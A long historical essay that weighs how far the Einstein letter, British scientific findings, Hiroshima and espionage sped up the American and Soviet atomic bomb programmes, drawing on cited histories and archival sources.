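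The American government had already heard that uranium might serve as an explosive before Einstein wrote. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official 1945 account, dates the first contact to March 1939, when George Pegram of Columbia University telephoned the Navy and arranged for the physicist Enrico Fermi to meet its representatives. Fermi told them about the possible explosive but was unsure whether a chain reaction would work. According to Ruzza, in *Dawn of a Thousand Sun*, Fermi's caution left the Navy lukewarm, and Roosevelt later told the economist Alexander Sachs what the Navy thought.

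That July, Szilard and the physicist Eugene Wigner visited Einstein on Long Island. They first wanted to warn Belgium, whose colony in the Congo had large deposits of uranium, but Sachs offered to take a message to Roosevelt. According to the Library of Congress' *Einstein's Fateful Letter*, Einstein and Szilard wrote that a chain reaction was almost certainly achievable soon and could lead to bombs, though perhaps ones too heavy for an aircraft. They asked Roosevelt to appoint someone to keep in touch with the physicists and help them find money, and noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czechoslovak mines.

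The outbreak of war in Europe delayed Sachs's meeting with Roosevelt until 11 October. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2017), Roosevelt told him, "What you are after is to see the Nazis don't blow us up". Ten days later, the new Advisory Committee on Uranium held its first meeting under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. On 1 November it recommended buying four tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide for experiments.

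The Army and Navy provided the first money, $6,000, in February 1940. Columbia had spent only about $3,200 of it, on graphite and cadmium, when a larger contract began in November. Smyth puts the total for all approved projects at about $300,000 by November 1941, while the government's radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a budget of several million. Wellerstein, in *The Manhattan Project*, puts government spending on fission between 1939 and 1941 at around $15 million. That is hard to reconcile with Smyth's figure unless Wellerstein's includes some of the much larger spending of 1942.

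| Date | What officials had learned | What they did next |
|---|---|---|
| March 1939 | Fermi thinks a uranium explosive is possible but uncertain | The Navy expresses interest |
| October 1939 | Einstein and Szilard warn of bombs and of German interest | Roosevelt sets up a committee; $6,000 follows in February 1940 |
| Spring 1940 | Graphite looks more suitable for a chain reaction; a Berlin institute is working on uranium | Columbia gets a $40,000 contract in November |
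| May 1941 | An American review recommends a stronger effort | Officials approve $267,000 in July |
| Summer and autumn 1941 | British scientists conclude that a bomb is practicable | Roosevelt agrees to expand the work and find special funds |
| 1942 | Research goes well and officials think Germany may be ahead | Roosevelt approves a $400 million production programme |

Roosevelt heard the warning and acted on it, so the letter clearly changed a decision. But that decision led to very little spending, and the large increases in funding came after other news.

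### Why the Americans hesitated

The committee's members understood that a bomb was possible in theory, but their difficulty was getting the material. More than 99 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which hinders a chain reaction. The useful form, uranium-235, is chemically identical but very slightly lighter, so a factory would have to separate the two by weight. Nobody had done this on anything like the scale a bomb seemed to need.

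In June 1940 Roosevelt moved the committee into a new organisation for military research under the engineer Vannevar Bush. Bush and his deputy, the chemist James Conant, doubted that uranium research justified using many of the country's scientists when other war work needed them. Conant even argued for shelving it until after the war. According to *A bomb without Einstein?* (Wellerstein, 2014), the committee thought by early 1941 that bombs were feasible but unlikely to arrive soon.

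Briggs then asked for an outside review, and Bush arranged one through the National Academy of Sciences, led by the physicist Arthur Compton. Compton's *Report of the Uranium Committee* recommended in May 1941 that the government spend the next six months on an intensified effort. Most of the proposed work was aimed at a chain reaction in ordinary uranium, which would be useful sooner for producing power or radioactive poisons than for a bomb. Compton thought atomic bombs "can hardly be anticipated before 1945".

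Compton's forecast does not show when the United States would have built a bomb without any help from Britain, even though the first American test took place in July 1945. Compton gave 1945 as the earliest likely date and expected most applications to take longer than the estimates. The forecast also assumed "normal, high pressure development", which nobody had yet agreed to pay for.

### The British report

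In the summer of 1941 Britain's own uranium committee, code-named MAUD, reported that a bomb containing about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT (MAUD Committee, 1941). It estimated that a plant costing about £5 million could produce enough uranium-235 for three bombs a month, and that the material for the first could be ready by the end of 1943. The members wrote that they had begun "with more skepticism than belief", which probably made their conclusion more persuasive.

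Bush and Conant saw a draft during the summer, although the official copy did not reach Conant until 3 October. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist working in Britain, came to find out why the Americans were doing so little. In August he visited Ernest Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley and discussed the findings in front of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had known nothing about the project. Conant complained to Bush that this "does not help the cause of secrecy!", as quoted by the Nuclear Museum.

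Oliphant convinced Lawrence, and Lawrence convinced Compton. Conant later said that their opinions "counted heavily with Bush" but that the MAUD report was "more significant", according to extracts from Richard Rhodes's history collected in fiefoe's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (2021). Conant also changed his mind. In September 1941, faced with plans for a definite weapon, he said that if anyone was going to make it, "we must do it first", according to the Nuclear Museum's *Moving Forward* (2014).

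Bush summarised the British conclusions for Roosevelt on 9 October, without waiting for Compton's committee to check them. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, Roosevelt told him to move as fast as possible but to stop short of building production plants. Compton's group reported on 6 November that fission bombs might be available in significant quantity within three or four years if every possible effort were made. By the time Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December, Bush was reorganising the work under his own control.

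These dates fit the view that the British findings changed the decision. The effort increased soon after the findings, and Bush presented them to the president as the reason for the increase. Conant's testimony also supports this view. There is no comparable evidence that the Einstein letter, by then two years old, influenced the decision in 1941.

### Would the bomb have come at the same time without the letter?

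Wellerstein thinks the United States might have built the bomb without the letter. Roosevelt already knew something about fission, so he might have set up a similar committee anyway. Even if he hadn't, it isn't obvious that the committee was necessary, because the Manhattan Project, the full production programme of 1942, grew out of Bush's takeover of the uranium work and the British findings. Wellerstein considers what would have happened without the letter "a silly question" in one sense, since nobody can change one event and calculate the rest of history. He claims only that there is no clear reason to expect a very different outcome.

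Ruzza reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. Ruzza argues that Szilard was so determined that he would have found another way to reach Roosevelt. He and Einstein had tried to recruit the aviator Charles Lindbergh as a messenger, and learned of his political sympathies only from his radio speech in September 1939. If Einstein had refused to sign, Szilard might have turned to Fermi.

Ruzza's alternative history removes only the letter. Another messenger delivers the same warning, perhaps a few weeks later, and Roosevelt sets up much the same committee. This is close to preemption, and it shows that the letter was replaceable, but not whether the warning mattered. Wellerstein's argument goes further by allowing for a world with no committee at all.

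Other writers give the letter far more credit. The Nuclear Museum has "no doubt" that it was vital, and the Library of Congress states that it led to the Manhattan Project. The historian Michael Stoff, in *The "Einstein Letter"*, calls it a tipping point. The main evidence for this view is the sequence of events. The letter produced the committee, which became a section of Bush's organisation and then the body that started the bomb programme. Gosling's official history *The Manhattan Project* (1999) makes a more modest claim, that Roosevelt's approval of uranium research was the first of many decisions that led to the bomb.

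The events did happen in this order, but each might have happened without the one before. Bush would still have wanted an organisation for military science, and British scientists would still have brought their findings to it. The government is also partly responsible for the letter's fame. Wellerstein notes that officials slipped the letter into many early copies of Smyth's account, which helped to justify the bomb by associating it with a famous pacifist.

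The better argument for the letter is that the early research the committee funded saved time later. By the end of 1941, Fermi's group at Columbia had worked out most of the theory of a slow chain reaction and developed a way to test reactor designs. The group judged each design by its multiplication factor, the average number of neutrons produced for each one in the previous generation. A self-sustaining reaction needs a factor of at least 1, and in the autumn of 1941 Fermi reported about 0.87. Without the committee's contract, the group might have been much further at that point from the chain reaction it achieved in December 1942.

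Harold Urey's group, also at Columbia, was studying ways to separate uranium-235. Smyth says the reorganisation of December 1941 hardly affected this work, which suggests that the crash programme built on what the group had already done.

Even so, Smyth judged overall that "the tangible progress was not great" in the eighteen months to December 1941. Nobody had achieved a chain reaction or separated an appreciable amount of uranium-235, and the supply of pure materials was still largely at the discussion stage. Some of the research would also have gone ahead without the committee. Gosling points out that private foundations paid for most of the university work during 1939 and 1940. Lawrence's cyclotron at Berkeley was available for the experiments that identified plutonium, a second possible bomb material.

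A rough upper limit on the time at stake is eleven months, which is how long Columbia's main contract had been running when Bush went to Roosevelt. If none of that work would have happened without the committee, Fermi would have had to do it all from October 1941. At the same pace, the reactor would have been delayed by about eleven months. With far more money, the delay would probably have been shorter, because a lack of materials had held up the most important experiment.

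The bomb tested in July 1945 used plutonium, which came from reactors, but the one dropped on Hiroshima three weeks later used uranium-235. If only the reactor work had been delayed, the first bomb would have been the uranium one, about three weeks after the actual test. So the letter could have saved much more than three weeks only if the committee's work on separating uranium also brought the Hiroshima bomb forward. It may have done so, perhaps by some months, but the evidence doesn't show how much.

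The committee may also have slowed things down. Scientists complained about its leisurely pace, and some participants later blamed excessive early secrecy for the delay. When Bush took over in 1940, he followed the wishes of the Army and Navy and excluded foreign-born scientists from membership, though these scientists had been the most eager to make progress. Without the committee, the United States might have had less uranium research in 1941, but perhaps fewer officials would have believed that someone was already dealing with the problem.

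A few months could have mattered a great deal. Wellerstein estimates that the project only just produced three bombs by the summer of 1945, and that a slightly longer delay could easily have left the United States without one until after the war. Although the letter probably changed the date only modestly, it might have had a large effect on how the war ended, which is a reason to be careful with the phrase "about the same time".

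### The warning behind the British report

Even if the MAUD report's technical findings were what changed American policy, a warning may still have sped up the bomb, because the report itself grew out of one. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, wrote a two-part memorandum. One part contained calculations, and the other urged the government to act because Germany might already be building the same weapon.

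Their calculation changed the question physicists were asking. Most earlier work concerned slow neutrons in ordinary uranium. Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, showed why a bomb that relied on slow neutrons would be a poor one. The reaction would take at least a ten-thousandth of a second to grow by a factor of *e* (about 2.7), so the uranium would heat up, burst its container and fly apart before releasing much more energy than an ordinary explosive.

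They then considered a ball of nearly pure uranium-235, in which fast neutrons could cause fission directly. A neutron would travel about 2.6 centimetres before hitting a nucleus. If the ball is too small, too many neutrons escape through its surface for the reaction to sustain itself. Frisch and Peierls found that the critical radius was 0.8 times the distance a neutron travels, or about 2.1 centimetres. At a density of 15 grams per cubic centimetre, the mass is:

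*4/3 × π × 2.1³ × 15 ≈ 580 grams*

They rounded this to 600 grams and suggested about a kilogram for a bomb. The reaction would grow by a factor of *e* every four billionths of a second, about 25,000 times faster than with slow neutrons, so the ball would release much of its energy before blowing apart.

The figure was too low. The MAUD Committee's bomb needed about eleven kilograms, and in November 1941 Compton's committee gave only a range of 2 to 100 kilograms. But a factory might have been able to produce even eleven kilograms during the war. Wellerstein observes that German scientists predicted more accurately how much uranium a bomb would need. The British programme may have moved faster partly because its founders were too optimistic about the amount.

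In the other part of the memorandum, Frisch and Peierls argued that no shelter could protect people from such a bomb and that the best response to a German bomb would be to threaten Germany with another. They wanted production to start "as soon and as rapidly as possible", even if Britain never intended to attack with the bomb. They also asked the government to keep the memorandum secret, because a rumour about separating uranium might give a German scientist the idea.

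Oliphant passed the memorandum to Sir Henry Tizard, who oversaw scientific work on air warfare and had the physicist George Thomson convene what became the MAUD Committee. All of this would have happened without Einstein's letter. But if there had been no warnings at all about a German bomb, Frisch and Peierls would not have had the reason they gave for acting so urgently, and the committee might not have been formed.

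### Which mattered more, the finding or the alarm?

The United States between October 1939 and the spring of 1941 comes close to a case of alarm without the finding that a few kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb. Roosevelt had heard that the Nazis might build a bomb. In April 1940 the Uranium Committee learned that much of a Berlin research institute was working on uranium, and in May 1941 Compton warned against letting an enemy build one first. Officials spent at most a few hundred thousand dollars in response to these warnings. They moved much faster once they heard how little uranium-235 a bomb would need.

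That comparison suggests that the finding did more than the alarm to change American policy, but other things were changing too. Berkeley physicists showed in 1941 that plutonium could undergo fission, and the United States was moving closer to war. Smyth describes a change in "the whole national psychology" that made sums that had once seemed enormous seem obviously necessary. The same alarm may have had more effect on people who expected to be fighting soon.

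It is harder to find a government that learned a bomb was feasible without also being alarmed that an enemy might build one. The closest example is Germany. Early in 1942, German Army Ordnance judged that a bomb was technically feasible but would be expensive, risky and slow to build. The Germans also expected to win the war soon, so they settled for a small reactor programme. Believing that a bomb was possible was not enough to make a government build one, at least when its leaders saw no pressing need.

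In September 1941, the British plans persuaded Conant that a weapon was feasible, and he thought the work couldn't wait because someone else might get one first.

Other physicists would probably have made the calculation before long. Frisch and Peierls noted that all the relevant theory was already in print, and the MAUD Committee thought its approach would occur to "any capable physicist". Whether the Americans would have reached the same result by November 1941 without British help is disputed. Smyth says Compton's committee did not see the British report, and so calls the British and American reviews "independent evaluations", but *The British Mission* says the committee received copies. Even by Smyth's account, the reviews weren't fully independent. Lawrence, a committee member, had spoken to Oliphant in August, and Bush and Conant wanted another study partly because they knew the British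 were optimistic.

Without either the British finding or the British alarm, the American effort would probably have grown more slowly. Wellerstein thinks a bomb by the summer of 1945 would have been unlikely if the effort had stayed as it was in early 1941. The effort might have grown anyway, since Compton was already asking for more money and the country was about to enter the war. But if Bush had gone to Roosevelt a year later and everything else had taken as long, the first test would have come in July 1946. By then the war would probably have been over, and the government might have felt much less pressure to finish quickly.

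### Fear of a German bomb

Fear of a German atomic bomb lay behind Einstein's letter, the Frisch–Peierls memorandum and the American crash programme. That makes it a common cause, which is something that produces two events and can make one look like the cause of the other. Einstein warned about Germany in 1939, and the United States was racing Germany in 1942, but his warning may have done little to start that race. Bush and Roosevelt had other reasons to be afraid. Scientists in Berlin had discovered fission, and British scientists knew that Germany was interested in heavy water, a substance useful in reactors.

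But this fear often reached officials through the refugees who gave the warnings, who told them what a uranium bomb could do and what the Germans seemed to be working on. Pegram and Urey visited Britain in the autumn of 1941, and Smyth thought the sense of urgency they brought home was more valuable than any exact data. They didn't return until the first week of December, so their report can't explain Bush's approach to Roosevelt in October, but it could have helped keep up the pace afterwards. By the summer of 1942, when Bush recommended an all-out effort, he and his colleagues sincerely believed that Germany might be ahead.

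They were wrong. The German programme remained small after the review of 1942 and never came close to producing a bomb. Einstein later said that if he had known this, "I would have done nothing for the bomb". The mistake doesn't reduce how much fear of a German bomb sped up the American programme, because Roosevelt and Bush had to act on what they believed in 1941 and 1942.

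## Did warnings or Hiroshima turn the Soviet bomb into a crash programme?

In October 1941, Vannevar Bush took the MAUD Committee's conclusions to Roosevelt, who told him to move as fast as possible. That same month a spy's copy of the committee's report reached Moscow, and Soviet officials did nothing with it. Stalin approved a small research project a year later, and it was still small in the summer of 1945. Two weeks after the United States bombed Hiroshima, he made building an atomic bomb his government's highest priority.

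By then Soviet leaders had received appeals from their own scientists and secret reports about work in Britain, Germany and the United States. These signals came months apart, so we can compare what the leaders did after each one. The historian David Holloway, who wrote the first comprehensive history of the Soviet project, describes most of these signals in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018). The main figures besides Stalin were Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, and Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who led the research.

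| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| October 1941 | The MAUD report reaches Moscow | None |
| April 1942 | The physicist Georgy Flerov writes to Stalin | None known |
| By September 1942 | Reports arrive of German work on a bomb | Stalin signs a decree on 28 September that sets up a small project |
| November 1942 | Kurchatov reads the British reports and asks for a high-level committee | He becomes head of the research in February 1943, but gets no such committee |
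| September 1944 | Kurchatov complains to Beria about lack of support | Beria takes over the project in December |
| May 1945 | Beria and Kurchatov ask to expand the project | They request only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory |
| July 1945 | Truman tells Stalin about a powerful new weapon | Stalin may have told colleagues to hurry |
| 6 August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima | Stalin creates the Special Committee on 20 August; more than 600,000 people are involved by 1951 |

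### Warnings from Soviet scientists

Soviet physicists were thinking about a bomb before any spy reported on one. In 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that an explosive chain reaction would need about 10 kilograms of uranium-235, close to the MAUD Committee's figure. They started from a paper Rudolf Peierls had published openly, which was also the basis of the Frisch–Peierls memorandum. The German invasion in June ended this work before they could publish the result.

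Some physicists had already approached the armed forces. Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, argued that recent research pointed to a chain reaction in uranium-235 and urged the commissar to organise military work on it. Two months later Khlopin (1941), in *Conclusion of the Radium Institute of the Academy of Sciences*, was sceptical of a proposal from Maslov's institute to use uranium as an explosive. Vitaly Khlopin chaired the Academy's commission on uranium, so the proposal had failed to persuade one of the country's most influential experts.

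Flerov was more persistent. He was training as an air force engineer when he noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear physics, and he correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, he gave a seminar in Kazan on why the work should resume, then sent Kurchatov pages of calculations and a sketch of an experimental bomb. When Kurchatov didn't reply, Flerov wrote to Stalin, warning that once the West had a bomb, there would be "no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the work.

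Nobody knows whether Stalin saw this letter. The New York Review of Books, in a 1995 review of Holloway's history, doubts that the letter would have made a difference by itself.

Accounts differ on what did persuade Stalin. Holloway emphasises information about German work, which reached Stalin by a different route from the British reports. According to the New York Review of Books, both mattered. Another review, *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, credits Beria with first drawing Stalin's attention to British and American plans, early in 1942. Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025), in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*, think the leadership listened to scientists whose views the intelligence supported, and they mention a note from Beria to Stalin on the subject. The Presidential Library, a Russian archive, dates such a note to 6 October 1942. Stalin had signed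 the decree eight days earlier, so that note can't have prompted it, though Beria may well have raised the matter before then.

The physicist Abram Ioffe helped shape the decision by drafting the decree. But every account of the decision also includes secret reports about other countries' work, so none explains it by scientists' appeals alone.

The decree was modest. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Decree No. 2352 cc* (1942) required the Academy of Sciences to resume research, organise a special laboratory and report by 1 April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible. Even this work fell behind schedule. The Academy was supposed to have equipment for separating uranium-235 by 1 January, but the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Report of the Secretariat of Council of the People's Commissars of USSR* (1943) lists only a draft of it in February. Kovalchuk and colleagues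 write that Kurchatov began with 20 kilograms of uranium, two lathes, 30,000 roubles and ten apartments.

### Why the early signals had little effect

The German invasion is the most obvious explanation. In October 1941 the German army was approaching Moscow, and a weapon that might be ready in two or three years could not help. When Stalin signed the decree, his troops were fighting at Stalingrad, and Kurchatov found it very hard to recruit people whom other wartime projects also needed.

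But the invasion can't be the whole explanation, because the project stayed small after the danger had receded. By 1944 the Red Army was driving the Germans back, and Kurchatov's laboratory still had only about 100 staff, including support workers.

Another reason was that Beria distrusted his own spies. The MAUD report came from one of the Cambridge Five, well-placed British agents who sent so much good material that Beria wondered whether it was a trap. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995) quotes a Soviet intelligence officer who recalled that Beria suspected the enemy of trying to lure the country into "huge expenditures of resources and effort" on work with no future. The review that credits Beria with alerting Stalin also says he directed atomic espionage from the beginning of the war. Both claims can be true, because he could have collected the reports eagerly while doubting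 their contents.

Soviet scientists had doubts too. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, who supervised the project at first, said the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa had told him that the bomb was a matter for the future, not a weapon for the current war. Kurchatov hesitated to take the job because he wanted to help win the war and didn't see how a bomb could be ready in time.

Kurchatov became much more confident after reading the British reports in the autumn of 1942. On 27 November he wrote to Molotov that the task needed a special committee under the State Defence Committee, the small group that ran the war, with Molotov as chairman and leading scientists as members. Stalin created a committee much like this in August 1945, but with Beria as chairman. The government therefore had Kurchatov's advice for nearly three years before it acted on his main organisational proposal.

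In September 1944 Kurchatov tried again. In a letter to Beria (Kurchatov 1944, *Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program, to Lavrenti Beria*), he described foreign work on a scale never seen in the history of science and called the Soviet situation "completely unsatisfactory". Beria took charge of the project on 3 December. Kovalchuk and colleagues quote a former minister of the Soviet nuclear industry who considered this a turning point, and Holloway agrees that the work then moved faster.

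This is the best evidence that a scientist's appeal sped up the Soviet project before Hiroshima. It isn't conclusive, because Beria might have taken over the project without the letter. Holloway describes him as always seeking more to control. The effect on resources was also small. Holloway thinks the whole project involved about 1,000 people or fewer in early 1945. In May, Beria and Kurchatov asked for 400 more people at the laboratory, and the government approved more uranium mining and processing. They were asking for a larger research project, and there was no sign yet of the huge factories a bomb would need.

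### The decree of 20 August

The decree that followed Hiroshima was very different. *Soviet State Defense Committee Edict No. GKO-9887ss/op* (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1945) assigned a new Special Committee to supervise everything from scientific research to the production of bombs. The committee could set its own funding and staffing, which the planning agency had to include in the national budget as special expenses. Other organisations had no right to interfere in the project or ask about it. The committee had ten days to recommend which institutes and factories it should take over.

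Stalin confirmed the new priority when he met Kurchatov in January 1946. Kurchatov recorded in *Notes on the discussion* (1946) that Stalin wanted the work done quickly, crudely and "on a Russian scale", without looking for cheap methods. This was an extraordinary use of the country's remaining resources, because the war had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet people and devastated the western part of the country.

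According to official figures for 1951, about 200,000 people were mining uranium in Eastern Europe, mainly in East Germany, and more than 100,000 were prospecting or mining in the Soviet Union. Over 200,000 others worked in construction, and about 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory and the plants that made plutonium and enriched uranium.

Half of these people were looking for uranium or mining it, and getting uranium was one of the steps holding the project back. In August 1945 the government didn't know where it would get enough. Khariton had found about 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany after the German surrender, and Kurchatov thought this saved a year on the first experimental reactor. But a bomb programme needed much more, and the Soviets didn't learn how large the East German deposits were until 1946. The crash programme put much of its labour into this slow step, which the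 laboratory Kurchatov had asked for in May could not have done, so it very probably brought the first Soviet bomb forward.

### What Hiroshima added

Hiroshima removed the main reasons for ignoring the earlier reports. Beria could hardly dismiss the destruction of a city as disinformation, as he could a secret document, and no one could still think that a bomb would only be ready for some future war.

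The bomb was also more destructive than Soviet leaders had expected. Agents had predicted a yield of 5,000 tons of TNT for the American test in July, but the Hiroshima bomb released about three times as much energy.

It is less clear whether Stalin was surprised that the Americans used it. Carnegie Quarterly reports that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who was spying for the Soviet Union, had told Moscow that the Americans would bomb Japan if the test succeeded. By 2018, after much more material had come out of Russian archives, Holloway had seen no document showing that Moscow knew of the plan. He believed the attack was a shock. Stalin brought the Soviet invasion of Japanese-held territory forward by two days, apparently because he feared the war would end before he could claim the territory his allies had promised him.

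According to a Russian account from the Wilson Center, the war had been taking all of the Soviet Union's resources. Peace would have freed some of them for a bomb even without Hiroshima. But Germany surrendered in May, the same month Beria and Kurchatov asked for 400 people, so the end of the war in Europe did not by itself produce a crash programme. However, the three months between the surrender and Hiroshima are a short period to judge by, and Soviet forces were still preparing to fight Japan.

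The break with the United States is much harder to separate from Hiroshima. Kovalchuk and colleagues write that Soviet leaders expected their country to be the next target, but Holloway argues that Stalin didn't expect war for another twenty or thirty years and was more worried that the Americans would use their monopoly to dictate the postwar settlement. On that account, Hiroshima frightened Stalin because a rival had the bomb, and the American monopoly made the rivalry more dangerous.

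Stalin's other military spending gives a slight indication of what he would have done without Hiroshima. After the war he also invested heavily in rockets, radar and jet engines, though no comparable event had prompted him to. He would therefore probably have paid for a substantial bomb programme at some point just to prepare for a future war. But officials called the bomb "Problem Number One", and it's hard to explain why it overtook everything else within two weeks of Hiroshima unless the bombing itself had a large effect.

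Even without the attack on Hiroshima, something else might have prompted the crash programme. According to Carnegie Quarterly, Holloway concluded that Stalin would have wanted a bomb even if Truman had told him about the American one in advance, because the danger lay in the monopoly. If Japan had surrendered before August, the Americans would still have had a bomb and might have tested it in public. They did hold such a test in July 1946, with two Soviet observers present. If Stalin had waited until then to start his crash programme, and everything afterwards had taken as long, the first Soviet test would have come in July 1950, eleven months later than it did. The delay could have been shorter, since Stalin already had a good deal of secret information about the American bomb.

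### Did Stalin decide at Potsdam?

There is some evidence that Stalin already wanted to speed up the project before Hiroshima. At the Potsdam conference in July, shortly after the first American test, Truman told him that the United States had a weapon of unusual destructive force. Three Soviet participants, Marshal Georgy Zhukov, Molotov and the diplomat Andrei Gromyko, later recalled that Stalin responded in private with something like "we will have to speed up our project". The Nuclear Museum concludes that the Soviet government stepped up its programme immediately.

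Three memoirs are stronger evidence than one, but they may not be independent, because each author could have read or heard the others' versions. Witnesses also disagree about the simpler question of what Stalin said to Truman. Truman remembered Stalin saying he hoped the Americans would use the weapon against Japan. The British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, who was standing nearby, remembered only a thank-you, and Stalin's interpreter remembered only a nod. The New York Review of Books mentions another witness, a junior official who claimed to have overheard Stalin sending an order to accelerate the project, but gives his story little weight because his book contained serious errors.

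Stalin doesn't seem to have treated the bomb as an emergency immediately after Truman's remark. He kept to the existing date for attacking Japan and changed it only after Hiroshima, though this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the army may not have been ready to attack in July. The Nuclear Museum's example of an immediate response is an engineering council under Boris Vannikov. But Vannikov ran the munitions ministry until 20 August, when Stalin's decree moved him to head a technical council with many of the same members. The museum's example therefore looks like part of the response to Hiroshima.

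Stalin probably did say at Potsdam that the project needed to go faster, since he had every reason to. If so, Hiroshima was a somewhat less important cause of the crash programme. That wouldn't give Soviet scientists any more credit for it, because Stalin was still responding to a successful American test.

### The hydrogen bomb

Soviet decisions about the hydrogen bomb are a useful check because the scientists' advice and the American action came nearly eight months apart. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to heat light atoms until they fuse, which can release far more energy. Nobody had built one when Soviet weapons scientists met in June 1949 to discuss the idea. They thought a hydrogen bomb was probably possible, planned two years of research and recommended how to organise the work.

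*Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* reports that Beria made no new administrative decisions about these recommendations for the rest of the year. German Goncharov, who wrote it, worked at the main Soviet weapons laboratory and used archives closed to foreign historians. Holloway attributes Beria's inaction to his preoccupation with the first atomic bomb, which was reasonable because a hydrogen bomb needs an atomic one to set it off. But the Soviet Union successfully tested its atomic bomb on 29 August, and another five months passed without a decision from Beria. In December the head of the weapons laboratory assigned more theoretical physicists to the hydrogen bomb, a much smaller step than a decision by Beria would have been.

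On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that the United States would continue work on a hydrogen bomb. Within four days the Special Committee discussed the Soviet project, according to Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates*. On 26 February the Soviet government ordered the development of two designs and the production of tritium, a rare form of hydrogen that both would use. The first priority was a bomb equivalent to a million tons of TNT and weighing no more than five tons. A smaller model was to be ready for testing in June 1952.

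We also have direct and nearly conclusive evidence of the reason. According to Holloway, Beria sent Stalin a letter with the draft decrees, in which he wrote that the enemy seemed likely to get a new and very powerful weapon, and that the Soviet Union needed it as well, although it would be difficult and expensive to build. Beria may have exaggerated the American threat to get Stalin's signature, but in the previous eight months he had not used the scientists' recommendations to ask for one.

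Secret reports about a rival could also prompt Soviet leaders to act. In March 1948 Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of an American hydrogen bomb design. Stalin, Molotov and Beria received a translation on 20 April, and on 10 June the government ordered the weapons laboratory to investigate whether such a bomb was feasible. It also set up a second group of theorists, which included Andrei Sakharov. Beria had ignored a report of this kind in 1941, but after Hiroshima he knew that American weapons research could succeed, and he responded to this one within days.

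Soviet scientists would very likely have produced a hydrogen bomb even if Truman had said nothing, though they might have done so later. The Independent, discussing Holloway's history, argues that American restraint would not have stopped the arms race because Soviet research on the hydrogen bomb was "advancing under its own momentum". It is right about the research. By the autumn of 1948, Sakharov had thought of the design that the Soviet Union eventually tested, with alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel. The theorists could develop their ideas without a new decree, but nobody was going to build a special reactor for tritium without one, so the timing might have depended on when Beria acted on their recommendations.

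The Soviet hydrogen bomb shows how little extra urgency can do to speed up a programme. The United States tested its first large hydrogen device in November 1952, and a month later Beria told the scientists to make every effort to finish Sakharov's design. The government had already set a test date of March 1953, almost a year before the American test. The scientists missed that date and tested the bomb in August, though the pressure may have prevented a longer delay.

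An enormous American explosion in March 1954 had more effect, because it convinced Soviet scientists that a better bomb design existed. They had just given up on one of their own two designs and were losing faith in the other. By the end of April they had worked out that radiation from an atomic bomb could compress a separate charge of fusion fuel. They tested a bomb that worked this way in November 1955.

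### Scientists' advice and a rival's actions

In both 1945 and 1950, Soviet leaders approved a major programme only after the United States acted, although they had known for months or years what their scientists recommended. Hiroshima proved that an atomic bomb worked and showed that a rival had one. Truman's announcement in 1950 gave no proof that a hydrogen bomb was possible, yet Soviet leaders responded within weeks. They seem to have cared more about falling behind the United States than about having proof. By 1950, though, they already had an atomic industry and were deep in the Cold War, so the decision was much easier than Stalin's in 1945.

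Rivals influenced American decisions in much the same way. Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* describes how Truman's scientific advisers opposed the hydrogen bomb. Its supporters won partly by arguing that the Soviet Union, which had just tested an atomic bomb earlier than expected, might be ahead.

The dates alone, however, understate the scientists' contribution. When Stalin created the Special Committee, Kurchatov had a laboratory, a working cyclotron and two years of work on reactor design, and the 1950 decrees drew on research that scientists had already planned. Without that preparation, the leaders could have reacted just as quickly to the American actions but would have had less to build on. Some of the preparation came from scientists' appeals, but we can't credit all of it to their warnings, because the 1942 decree and the 1948 study of the hydrogen bomb also followed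 secret reports about foreign work.

These are only two decisions, and Stalin and Beria dominated both. They were unusually suspicious, and scientists who disagreed with them couldn't appeal to parliament or the newspapers. In the United States, Bush changed course in 1941 after British scientists told him a bomb was feasible, before any country had built one. He received the MAUD report from an ally and could discuss it with people he trusted, while Beria got it from a spy he suspected of deceiving him.

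## How much time did espionage save the Soviet Union?

The MAUD report that Beria distrusted in 1941 was one of many secrets that spies sent to Moscow. The most valuable spy was Klaus Fuchs, who moved to Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, in August 1944. He described the plutonium bomb in enough detail for Soviet scientists to build what was essentially a copy, which they tested in August 1949. Estimating how much time a stolen design saved raises the same difficulties as estimating how much time a warning saved. Unusually, officials and historians have tried to estimate the time saved in months and years.

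### At least eighteen months

British authorities arrested Fuchs in early 1950. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study for the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, concluded that Fuchs and three other men had advanced the Soviet atomic programme by at least 18 months.

The committee's staff based its estimate on the American experience. The United States didn't know which method of separating uranium-235 would work best, so it built three plants, each using a different method. Gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through porous barriers, turned out to be far better than the others, and Fuchs had worked on it in New York. Soviet scientists could therefore avoid many of the false leads that the Americans had followed. The staff thought the American project would have been at least 18 months further ahead by 1951 if the United States had known early in the war what the Soviet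 Union had learned from spies by the end of 1945.

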